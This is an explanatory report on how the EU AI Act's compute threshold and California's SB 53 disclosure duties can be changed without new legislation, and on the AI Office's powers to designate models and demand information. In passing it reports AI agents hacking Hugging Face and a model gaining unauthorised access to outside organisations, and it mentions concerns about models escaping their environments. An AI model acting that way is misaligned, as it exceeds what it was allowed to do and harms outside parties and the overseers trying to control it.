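# Powers to tighten AI disclosure rules without a new law

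## What an amendment power is and what it can change

Several governments have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report information to an authority or publish it. Some of these laws also let an official body change the requirements later without a new vote in the legislature. A provision that lets a body other than the legislature change part of a law's effect is called an amendment power.

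The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, shows why a legislature might want an amendment power. The Act presumes that a model belongs in its category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, that this threshold was meant to identify the most advanced models at any given time, and that only a handful of companies were making them. The threshold has not changed, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 public models that it estimates are at or above it, in a list that runs only to about the middle of 2025. Their developers range from OpenAI to the Saudi oil company Aramco. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median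 forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028.

A fixed threshold can also miss models that lawmakers wanted to cover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, starts at 10^26 training operations. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less, including some that advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for a gap in the law's coverage. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Anthropic now wants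 the threshold lowered to 10^25. A threshold can be too low for one purpose and too high for another, and a power to change it can be used to loosen a law as easily as to tighten it.

### Training compute and disclosure regimes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, a computer runs text or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by those two figures gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

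Lawmakers like this measure partly because developers know it early, since they have to plan a large training run and set aside computing resources before it starts. The AI Act can therefore require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should use it as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and update the thresholds as the technology and the market change.

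Training compute is also hard for outsiders to check, because AI companies mostly keep their training figures secret. When Epoch AI has to infer compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report. Four days before McCandlish's disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both men could be right about different companies, but a legislator setting a threshold would struggle to find out.

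Crossing such a line triggers a disclosure regime, which is a set of legal duties to report information to a government or to publish it. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission of those models and report serious incidents. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

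### Statutes and the rules made under them

A statute is the text a legislature passes. An agency, a ministry or the European Commission can make rules under a statute, but those rules bind companies only as far as the statute allows, and a court can strike down a rule that goes further. The 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act itself, so without an amendment power only the EU's legislators could change it.

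Passing a new law is slow. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024. In California, a new law ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the ways to avoid that wait: an urgency clause (which needs a two-thirds vote), a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. An amendment power avoids the legislative vote, but usually not the consultation and drafting.

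### The four things a power can change

- Who the law covers: the Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, or add other thresholds to it.
- What the terms mean: *SB 1047*, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have told a state agency to update the definition of "covered model" by regulation every year.
- What developers must disclose: if the industry code of practice under the AI Act was late or inadequate, the Commission could write common rules on how developers carry out their documentation and reporting duties.
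- When the duties apply: EU legislators needed a new law in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which a power over dates would have let an official body do alone.

Coverage and definitions are harder to separate than the list suggests, because changing a definition can change which models are covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model's original training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. SB 53 counts both, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is above the threshold. If the definition counted only the original training, the model would fall below the same threshold.

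This matters because developers can build a very capable model without a very large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and having the finished model use more than the optimal amount of computing power when it answers. The last method adds nothing to training compute, and none of the legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares counts computing at the time of use. Lowering a threshold far enough to catch such models would also cover many ordinary ones, so an official who can change what the law measures has a better remedy than one who can change only the number. Article 51, in the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, partly provides this power by letting the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators as well as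 amend the thresholds.

### Five instruments, from weakest to strongest

What matters most in comparing these powers is how much an official body can get done before it needs the legislature again.

On that measure a recommendation is the weakest instrument, because it changes nothing until lawmakers act on it. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the Legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update three of the law's definitions. A recommendation can still be ambitious. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for state safety standards, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown orders, but publishing them put no new duty on any developer.

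Guidance is an official reading of an existing law. It cannot add duties, and a court may read the law differently, but companies plan around it because the regulator that wrote it will also enforce the law. Guidance can matter a good deal when the statute is vague. For example, the AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which an engineer cannot measure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's guidelines use training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text, to help identify a general-purpose model.

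A designation decision binds only the model or company it names and does not change the general threshold. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk category on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, based on factors such as the model's capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate. This is a sensible way to deal with one powerful model that the compute threshold misses, but it would be laborious for many models because each needs its own decision.

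General rules bind everyone who meets a description. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) distinguishes two forms in the EU. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of a law, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law. The American equivalent of both is an agency regulation. If the Commission moved the 10^25 threshold, it would do so by delegated act, and every developer with a model between the old and new thresholds would gain or lose duties at once.

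Automatic adjustment needs no further decision. A statute could, for instance, cover every model whose training run is within a factor of ten of the largest to date, and the threshold would then rise as the largest run grew. This approach ranks first only because changes don't have to go back to the legislature. But it gives officials the least power, because lawmakers choose the formula in advance and officials cannot correct a bad one without a separate power.

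### Three stages of delay

Procedural delay is the time from the start of work on a change to the day companies must comply with it. It has three stages: deciding to act, completing the procedure, and giving companies time to comply.

People tend to overlook the time spent deciding, because it often has no deadline. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary", and the Commission judges when that is. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of late July still set the threshold at 10^25.

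Completing the procedure means drafting the text, consulting on it and waiting out any period in which another body can object. US agencies normally publish a draft rule, take public comments and then issue the final version, a process called notice and comment. This stage is the easiest to predict because the law sets out most of the steps.

Companies then need time to comply, perhaps to set up an incident-reporting system or to document a model they have already trained. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, nearly 13 months after publication, and enforcement began a year after that. Companies might need less time to comply with a new threshold if they already keep the right records, but small developers covered for the first time probably do not.

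These delays matter because AI development moves quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. If that rate continued, the largest training runs would use eight times as much compute after the 18 months a rule might take to go from first draft to compliance. Better algorithms could make the rule outdated even sooner.

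### Why legislatures grant these powers and why they limit them

The main reason to grant an amendment power is that legislators have to write the law before they know much about what they are regulating. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure regimes are one response, because their reports can show what later rules should require. But that evidence is of little use if changing the rules takes another three years. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends that laws require regular updates to the thresholds and to the standards for counting compute.

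*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also warns that as more models cross a fixed line, the regulator may have too many to supervise, and more developers take on duties meant for a few. California lawmakers foresaw some of this. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, links the annual review to the risk that the law's scope will gradually widen.

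One argument for limiting an amendment power is that moving a threshold changes who bears a legal burden, a decision normally made by elected representatives. It can also change which companies succeed in the market. Sacks objected to a 10^25 cutoff, arguing that its costs would fall on smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. Companies also want to know before they begin a training run which rules will apply when it ends.

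Legislatures have mostly responded to these worries by attaching conditions to the power. EU law bars the Commission from changing the essential parts of a statute. SB 1047 would have required a new Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations. The California Department of Technology's advice is non-binding, but the department must still consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify whom it covers. A training-compute threshold is predictable and simple to apply, but hard for outsiders to verify as long as companies keep their figures secret.

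## How the European Commission can move the AI Act's threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's 10^25 threshold itself, whereas California's technology department can only advise. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change only with a large majority. The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026, although France asked for a new threshold almost two years earlier.

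### The wording of Article 51(3)

Under the provision, as it appears in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in the article's first two paragraphs and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The provision lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for an update.

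"Shall adopt" puts a duty on the Commission. EU drafters can instead write "is empowered to adopt", since the standard clauses in the institutions' 2016 agreement on law-making, which the Council of the EU (2015) circulated in draft, offer both. The AI Act uses the weaker wording in the next article, for the criteria on designating single models, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act* shows. So the legislators seem to have wanted the Commission to keep the threshold up to date, rather than just allowing it to.

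"When necessary" makes this duty much weaker, because it leaves the timing to the Commission. The legislators could have set a deadline, as they did in 2026 for a different power, on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law. That deadline is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A deadline makes a duty much easier to enforce. Sweden sued the Commission for missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Anyone suing over the compute threshold would first have to prove that a change had become necessary. Judges give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions, so such a case would probably fail while experts disagree about where the threshold should be set.

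People have good reason to disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. It is meant to identify models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and the article's two examples of technological change support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets everyone train with more compute for the same money, so the leading models move further above 10^25 and a model just over that line is no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. The text does not specify how the Commission should weigh the two.

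*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should change over time. It says thresholds and benchmarks should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risk. It also says the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, should consult scientists, industry and civil society before any change. Recitals cannot create duties, but courts use them to interpret the Act's articles.

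Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in both of the article's first two paragraphs, but only the second paragraph contains a number. The reference to the first paragraph may be left over from drafting. A 2023 compromise text from the Council of the EU used two numerical thresholds, one for training compute and one for the number of business users. The final Act puts the user figure (10,000 registered business users in the EU) in an annex. The Commission could argue that the reference allows new numerical thresholds under the first paragraph, but it would be a weak basis for a rule that companies are likely to challenge.

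The power to supplement benchmarks and indicators may turn out to matter more than the power over the number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk, and no change to the figure would fix that. A benchmark could. One report in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a method:

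1. Choose a varied set of tests of general ability, such as MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming).
2. Use principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, to turn the results into one capability measure.
3. Pick a reference model, and treat any model that scores at least as well as having high-impact capabilities.

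The regulator would make much of the policy decision by choosing the reference model. It would also have to replace tests as models reached the top scores.

Benchmarks also have a legal drawback. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only for models above the compute threshold, and the developer of such a model has to argue that it lacks them. A delegated act that added a benchmark would help the Commission show that a model qualified, but it probably could not create a second presumption. The Commission also still needs some kind of compute figure for early warning, because a developer can calculate training compute before a run starts but has no test scores until there is a model to test.

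### The powers over the annexes

Moving the threshold changes which developers have the heavier duties. Articles 52 and 53 also let the Commission amend, by delegated act, three annexes that affect what developers have to document and which developers it can single out.

Annex XI lists the contents of the technical file that providers of general-purpose models keep for the AI Office and national authorities. The file covers the model's design, training process, data, training compute and energy consumption. Providers of systemic-risk models must also include their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the level of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile.

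Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend the list in Annex XI in light of technological developments. It could, for example, require developers to record how much computing power a model uses when it answers, or to separate the compute for original training from the compute for reinforcement learning. This would be useful because developers increasingly improve performance through reinforcement learning and by using more compute when a model answers. But the additions would only inform regulators who request the file, because developers don't have to publish it.

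Article 53(5) also lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating the figures in the file, above all compute and energy. The choice of method can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, compare two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's parameters and training data, as in the Llama calculation earlier. The other uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they actually reach.

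Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. At 35%, it is about 9.1 × 10^24, just below. A standard method for calculating the total would stop developers from choosing whichever assumption keeps them below the threshold. The method would formally apply only to the documentation, but a company could hardly report one total there and rely on another to stay out of the systemic-risk category.

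Annex XII lists the information developers must give to companies that build products on their models, including the model's architecture and size, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The Commission could add known weaknesses or the results of safety tests. The companies receiving this information may notice problems that a regulator would miss, but they cannot impose penalties.

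Annex XIII contains the criteria for designating a single model as a systemic risk, so changing it would affect which models can be designated, not what goes into a file. Prighter's *Annex XIII* starts with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. It also includes the figure of 10,000 business users as a sign that a model has a large impact on the EU market. Article 52(4) lets the Commission change the annex by "specifying and updating the criteria". Lowering the user figure would clearly count as updating, but it is more doubtful whether adding a wholly new criterion would. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the Commission's external studies, proposes a way to measure how widely a model is used, which the Commission could add to the annex to make the existing criteria more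 precise.

### The procedure, step by step

The Commission has no deadline for preparing a delegated act. Under the 2016 agreement, it must carry out an impact assessment if it expects the act to have significant economic, environmental or social effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, its internal quality-control body, then checks the assessment. A much lower threshold would probably require an assessment, while a higher one might not because it would affect few companies.

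The Commission must then consult experts chosen by each member state. It has to send them the draft early enough for them to prepare, and if it later changes the substance, it must give them another chance to respond. Parliament and the Council receive every document at the same time as the experts and can send their own people to the meetings. The experts do not vote, so the Commission can go ahead against their advice. Doing so often would be unwise, because many of them work for the governments that sit in the Council.

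Members of the public and companies normally have four weeks to comment on the draft. The European Commission's page *Implementing acts*, which also explains delegated acts, lists exceptions for emergencies and for cases in which people have already contributed. The comment period can overlap with the expert consultation.

Next the Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, but the act does not yet bind anyone. The period for objections begins only when both institutions have the text in all the EU's official languages.

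Article 97 of the AI Act gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act from the Commission, and either one can extend this by another three. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added new powers to the article but kept these periods. Most EU laws allow only two months, extendable by two. The delegated act can enter into force early if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object.

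Parliament and the Council can object to the Commission's change, but neither can edit the text. Objecting is also hard. In Parliament, the treaties require a majority of all members, which is 361 of 720 regardless of how many attend. In the Council, an objection needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany, for example, could block a threshold only with the support of at least 18 other governments or a majority in Parliament.

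If nobody objects, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. It enters into force on the date it sets, or on the twentieth day after publication if it sets none.

Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, in which a delegated act takes effect at once and the Commission repeals it if Parliament or the Council later objects. The 2016 agreement reserves this for exceptional cases, including security and safety, and the underlying law has to provide for it. Because the AI Act does not, the Commission could not lower the threshold before Parliament and the Council had a chance to object, even if a model below it caused a serious incident, though it could still designate that one model.

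The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on its use of the power by about the start of November 2028. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, by the same majorities as for an objection. Revocation would leave earlier delegated acts in force, so Parliament could use it to block further changes to the threshold but would need new legislation to reverse changes already made.

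### A change begun in January 2027

Suppose Commission officials start work on a new figure on Monday, 4 January 2027. The table gives three possible calendars.

| Step | Every lawful shortcut | Ordinary steps, no extension | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work begins | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Draft goes to national experts | 11 January | 11 January | June |
| Public feedback | None | 11 January to 8 February | June to July |
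| Adoption and notification | 25 January | 15 February | September |
| Objection period ends | Mid-February | Mid-May | December, or March 2028 if extended |
| Entry into force | Late February | Late May | January 2028, or April 2028 if extended |
| Total | About 7 weeks | About 20 weeks | 12 to 15 months |

The seven-week calendar is lawful under Article 97 but very unlikely. It would require the Commission to write the draft in a week and skip public feedback because people have already contributed, translators to keep up, and Parliament and the Council to both approve within three weeks. The institutions would also have to agree that the change was urgent and obvious, and they have shown no sign of agreeing on either.

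The 20-week calendar better reflects how long the law requires if no one speeds up the process for the Commission. The three-month objection period takes up most of that time.

On the realistic calendar, the Commission would have five months to choose a number and agree on it internally. It already has groundwork from a group of experts that its science service, the JRC (2025), coordinated from September 2024 to June 2025. One of the group's six reports is about compute thresholds. But officials would still have to update the figures, decide whether to do an impact assessment, and choose whether to raise or lower the threshold.

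A recent delegated act on EU climate policy illustrates the consultation stage. The European Commission opened it to public feedback on 8 December 2025 and discussed the replies with national experts more than six weeks later, on 22 January 2026. Only 33 organisations had replied. A change that affected OpenAI, Google and Mistral would surely attract more responses.

Summer and winter breaks can also delay a delegated act. Under the 2016 agreement, the Commission does not send delegated acts to Parliament and the Council between 15 July and 20 August, or between 22 December and 6 January. These breaks apply when the objection period follows the agreement's standard model, which is "in principle" two months. It is unclear whether the AI Act's three-month period fits that model, but a careful Commission would assume that it does. An act not sent by mid-July would then wait until late August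 at the earliest.

These dates are for entry into force. Raising the threshold would immediately free developers below the new line from the systemic-risk duties. If the Commission lowered it instead, newly covered companies would need time to prepare, which the Commission could give them by having the new threshold apply a few months later.

If training runs kept growing at the rate mentioned earlier, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run in January 2027 would be a fortieth of the largest run a year later. The Commission would do better to set the threshold to suit the year in which it takes effect, and to start on the next change soon after finishing the last. Erben and colleagues propose something similar, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Article 51(3) permits this but does not require it.

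### What the treaty reserves for the legislature

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate power only over its "non-essential elements". The law must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation, according to the treaty text in a commentary by cep, a German think tank. The treaty does not define "essential", so judges have had to decide what it means.

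The early test for a law's essential elements favoured the Commission. In *Germany v Commission* (1992), Germany challenged penalties that the Commission had created for sheep farmers who made false claims for subsidies. The Court of Justice upheld the penalties because it counted as essential only provisions that give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of a policy, and these penalties did not.

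The Court was stricter in *Parliament v Council* (2012). The case concerned rules on what border guards could do during operations at sea, such as stopping people, seizing ships and taking passengers to another place. The rules had been made without Parliament's full involvement. The Court annulled them because they required political choices between competing interests and could interfere seriously with fundamental rights. It also held that judges must identify essential elements by objective factors and take account of the field concerned.

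A dispute about vacuum cleaners is closer to the compute threshold because it was about a technical measurement. EU law required energy labels to show how much energy a product consumed during use. The Commission wrote a delegated act that required manufacturers to test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container, and the manufacturer Dyson sued. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled the act because the Commission, though free to choose among test methods, had to choose one that measured what the legislators had asked for.

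Under these cases, the number 10^25 can hardly be essential in itself, since the legislators expressly told the Commission to change it. Raising it to 10^26 would almost certainly be lawful if the Commission showed that 10^25 no longer picked out leading models. The risk with a much lower threshold is that it might not measure what it is supposed to measure under the Act, which is the problem that lost the Commission the *Dyson* case.

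If the Commission cut the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the rules would cover a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as Llama 3.1-405B. Training it would take about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Built with 2024 methods, such a model would be far behind the most advanced models of 2027, so the Commission would have to show that newer methods produce models close to the frontier with that much compute. It might be able to, since algorithms have improved a lot, but McCandlish's disclosure about Claude would not be enough. That disclosure was about models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a limit 20 times higher than the lowered threshold.

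A cut to 10^23 would almost certainly fail. The Commission's guidelines already use that figure to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Using it for systemic risk as well would put nearly every general-purpose model in a category that legislators meant for the most capable ones, and so effectively abolish the distinction between the two sets of duties. In 2012 the Court reserved political choices of that kind for legislators. The Commission could reply that the threshold creates only a presumption, and that Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model is an exception. But the provider has to prove it, and the Act can't sensibly be read as requiring almost every provider of a general-purpose model to seek an exception.

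Whether the Commission can add a new reporting duty depends on where in the Act the duty would go. Adding an item to Annex XI would probably be lawful if the item reflected a real change in technology. The Commission could not use the same power to make developers publish their technical files, report incidents within 24 hours or disclose models that they use only internally, because those duties would belong in the Act's articles and Article 53(6) covers only the annexes. A delegated act imposing them would fall outside the delegation, so a court would not need to consider the question of essential elements.

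The form of the delegated act also matters. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), the Court annulled a delegated act on EU infrastructure funding because the Commission had rewritten part of the law when it had the power only to supplement it. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds, so it can replace 10^25 in the text of the AI Act. But the Commission may only supplement the benchmarks and indicators, so it is safer to put those in a separate act that leaves the AI Act's wording unchanged. A single measure that did both would need careful drafting.

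### What the Commission has done so far

France was the first to call publicly for a change. In a document of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The Commission made no change by that date.

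By then Germany had joined in. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. No one in that account asked for a lower threshold. The Commission could use its amendment power to tighten the rules, but so far the interest has come mostly from governments that want to loosen them.

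Next came the internal priority list of February 2026. The news service MLex obtained the document, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, led with three priorities:

- procedural rules for general-purpose models
- regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision
- the AI Office's role in market surveillance

The Commission had postponed the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk and the method for estimating energy consumption. LexisNexis reported the threshold review in its summary of the same note, and added that the Commission might still adopt some of the postponed items that year.

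The list is modest compared with the powers described above. The postponed criteria correspond to the power over Annex XIII, and the energy method to the power in Article 53(5). That left the compute threshold as the only disclosure setting under active review. A review is a weaker commitment than a draft, and in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not promised a new threshold, although tens of models would probably cross the old one within months.

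The Commission was able to produce secondary legislation that year. Its top priority, a set of procedures for investigating and fining model providers, came out as a draft dated 12 March 2026, about a month after the list leaked. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) gives a four-week feedback period and planned adoption in the second quarter. But the Commission has a long queue. In *The AI Act*, Zenner recalled officials saying in 2024 that they had around 70 implementing and delegated acts to write.

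The delay is probably due more to politics than to workload. A higher threshold would have pleased France and Germany but looked like deregulation just as the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A lower one would have covered more European companies. Keeping the current threshold draws little objection, and the Commission can easily defend it because the Act requires a change only "when necessary".

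The legislators also left Article 51 unchanged when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's timeline of the Act, updated on 21 October 2026, mentions no change to the threshold. There is no public sign of a draft or adopted delegated act by early December. An act that the Commission adopted in the autumn would still be in its objection period and would not yet have changed the law, so the consolidated text alone could not rule one out. It would appear first in the EU's public register of delegated acts.

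## What the AI Office can demand without changing the threshold

The European Commission would realistically need a year or more to lower the AI Act's threshold, but it can act against a single model or company much sooner. It can place one model in the systemic-risk category, order a developer to answer questions, or interpret an existing duty more broadly than developers expected. The AI Office does most of this work, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to compel answers.

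### Designating a single model

A model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(1)(b), it also enters if the Commission decides that it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact". The reference to impact might allow the Commission to include a model well behind the frontier because a very large number of businesses depend on it.

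The Commission makes this judgement using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so no single one is decisive. This helps the Commission designate unusual models, but makes its decisions hard for developers to predict.

The Commission can start a case on its own initiative, including when it learns of a risky model that nobody has reported to it. It can also respond to a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. RGPD's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of the panel, currently 31 of its 60 members, must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The alert must include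 the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its powers to investigate, though it does not have to act on an alert.

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That was ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. On 9 October the members held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They also discussed AI systems that help to build their successors, and whether people can still monitor advanced models. The European Commission's web page *AI Scientific Panel*, last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert.

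The European Commission's *Article 52* sets no deadline for a designation and requires no public comment period. Parliament and the Council cannot block a designation. The Commission must hear the developer first, because EU law gives everyone the right to be heard before an individual decision that would harm them. A simple case might take a few weeks. The Commission would probably spend much longer on its first designation, since the company could challenge the decision in court and other developers would be watching.

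Once the Commission has designated a model, its developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. A company that thinks the original decision was wrong would instead have to sue in the EU's General Court within two months, and its duties would continue during the case unless the judges suspended them.

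There is no public sign that the Commission had designated any model by early December 2026. One likely reason is that the leading developers' best models already exceed 10^25 FLOP, so designating them would add nothing.

The Commission also does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The Commission may leave out trade secrets, but that seems unlikely to justify withholding the whole list. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell which developers have accepted that their models belong in this category.

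### Questions that companies must answer

Article 91 lets the Commission ask any developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires the developer to keep, or for any other information needed to check its compliance. According to RGPD's *Article 91*, the AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 91*. The Commission sets the deadline and can extend it if the developer gives good reasons before it expires.

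The scientific panel can also prompt a request. This takes the support of only a third of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so 20 experts could ask for information about a model even if fewer than 31 would support an alert about it.

A regulator can get much of what a permanent reporting duty would provide, without amending anything, by repeatedly asking the same company about its security incidents. A request cannot create such a duty, however, and the main difference is that the answers go to the Commission and the public may never see them.

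The first serious use of this power followed two incidents in July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Inside IT covered the two companies' admissions on 22 and 31 July, according to the links in its article *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). At that time the AI Office could only ask questions informally.

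It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after its new powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they carried the title "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the contents to the news site Euractiv two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know:

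- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, and others had ignored informal questions.

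In October, Virkkunen named recipients of the security questions for the first time, confirming that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. One of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Citing the same report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient.

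These topics match the August requests, so Euronews was probably describing the same letters. If so, OpenAI received a formal demand about a month after its admission, which is very fast for EU regulation. The Commission had no power to send one for the first 11 days of that month.

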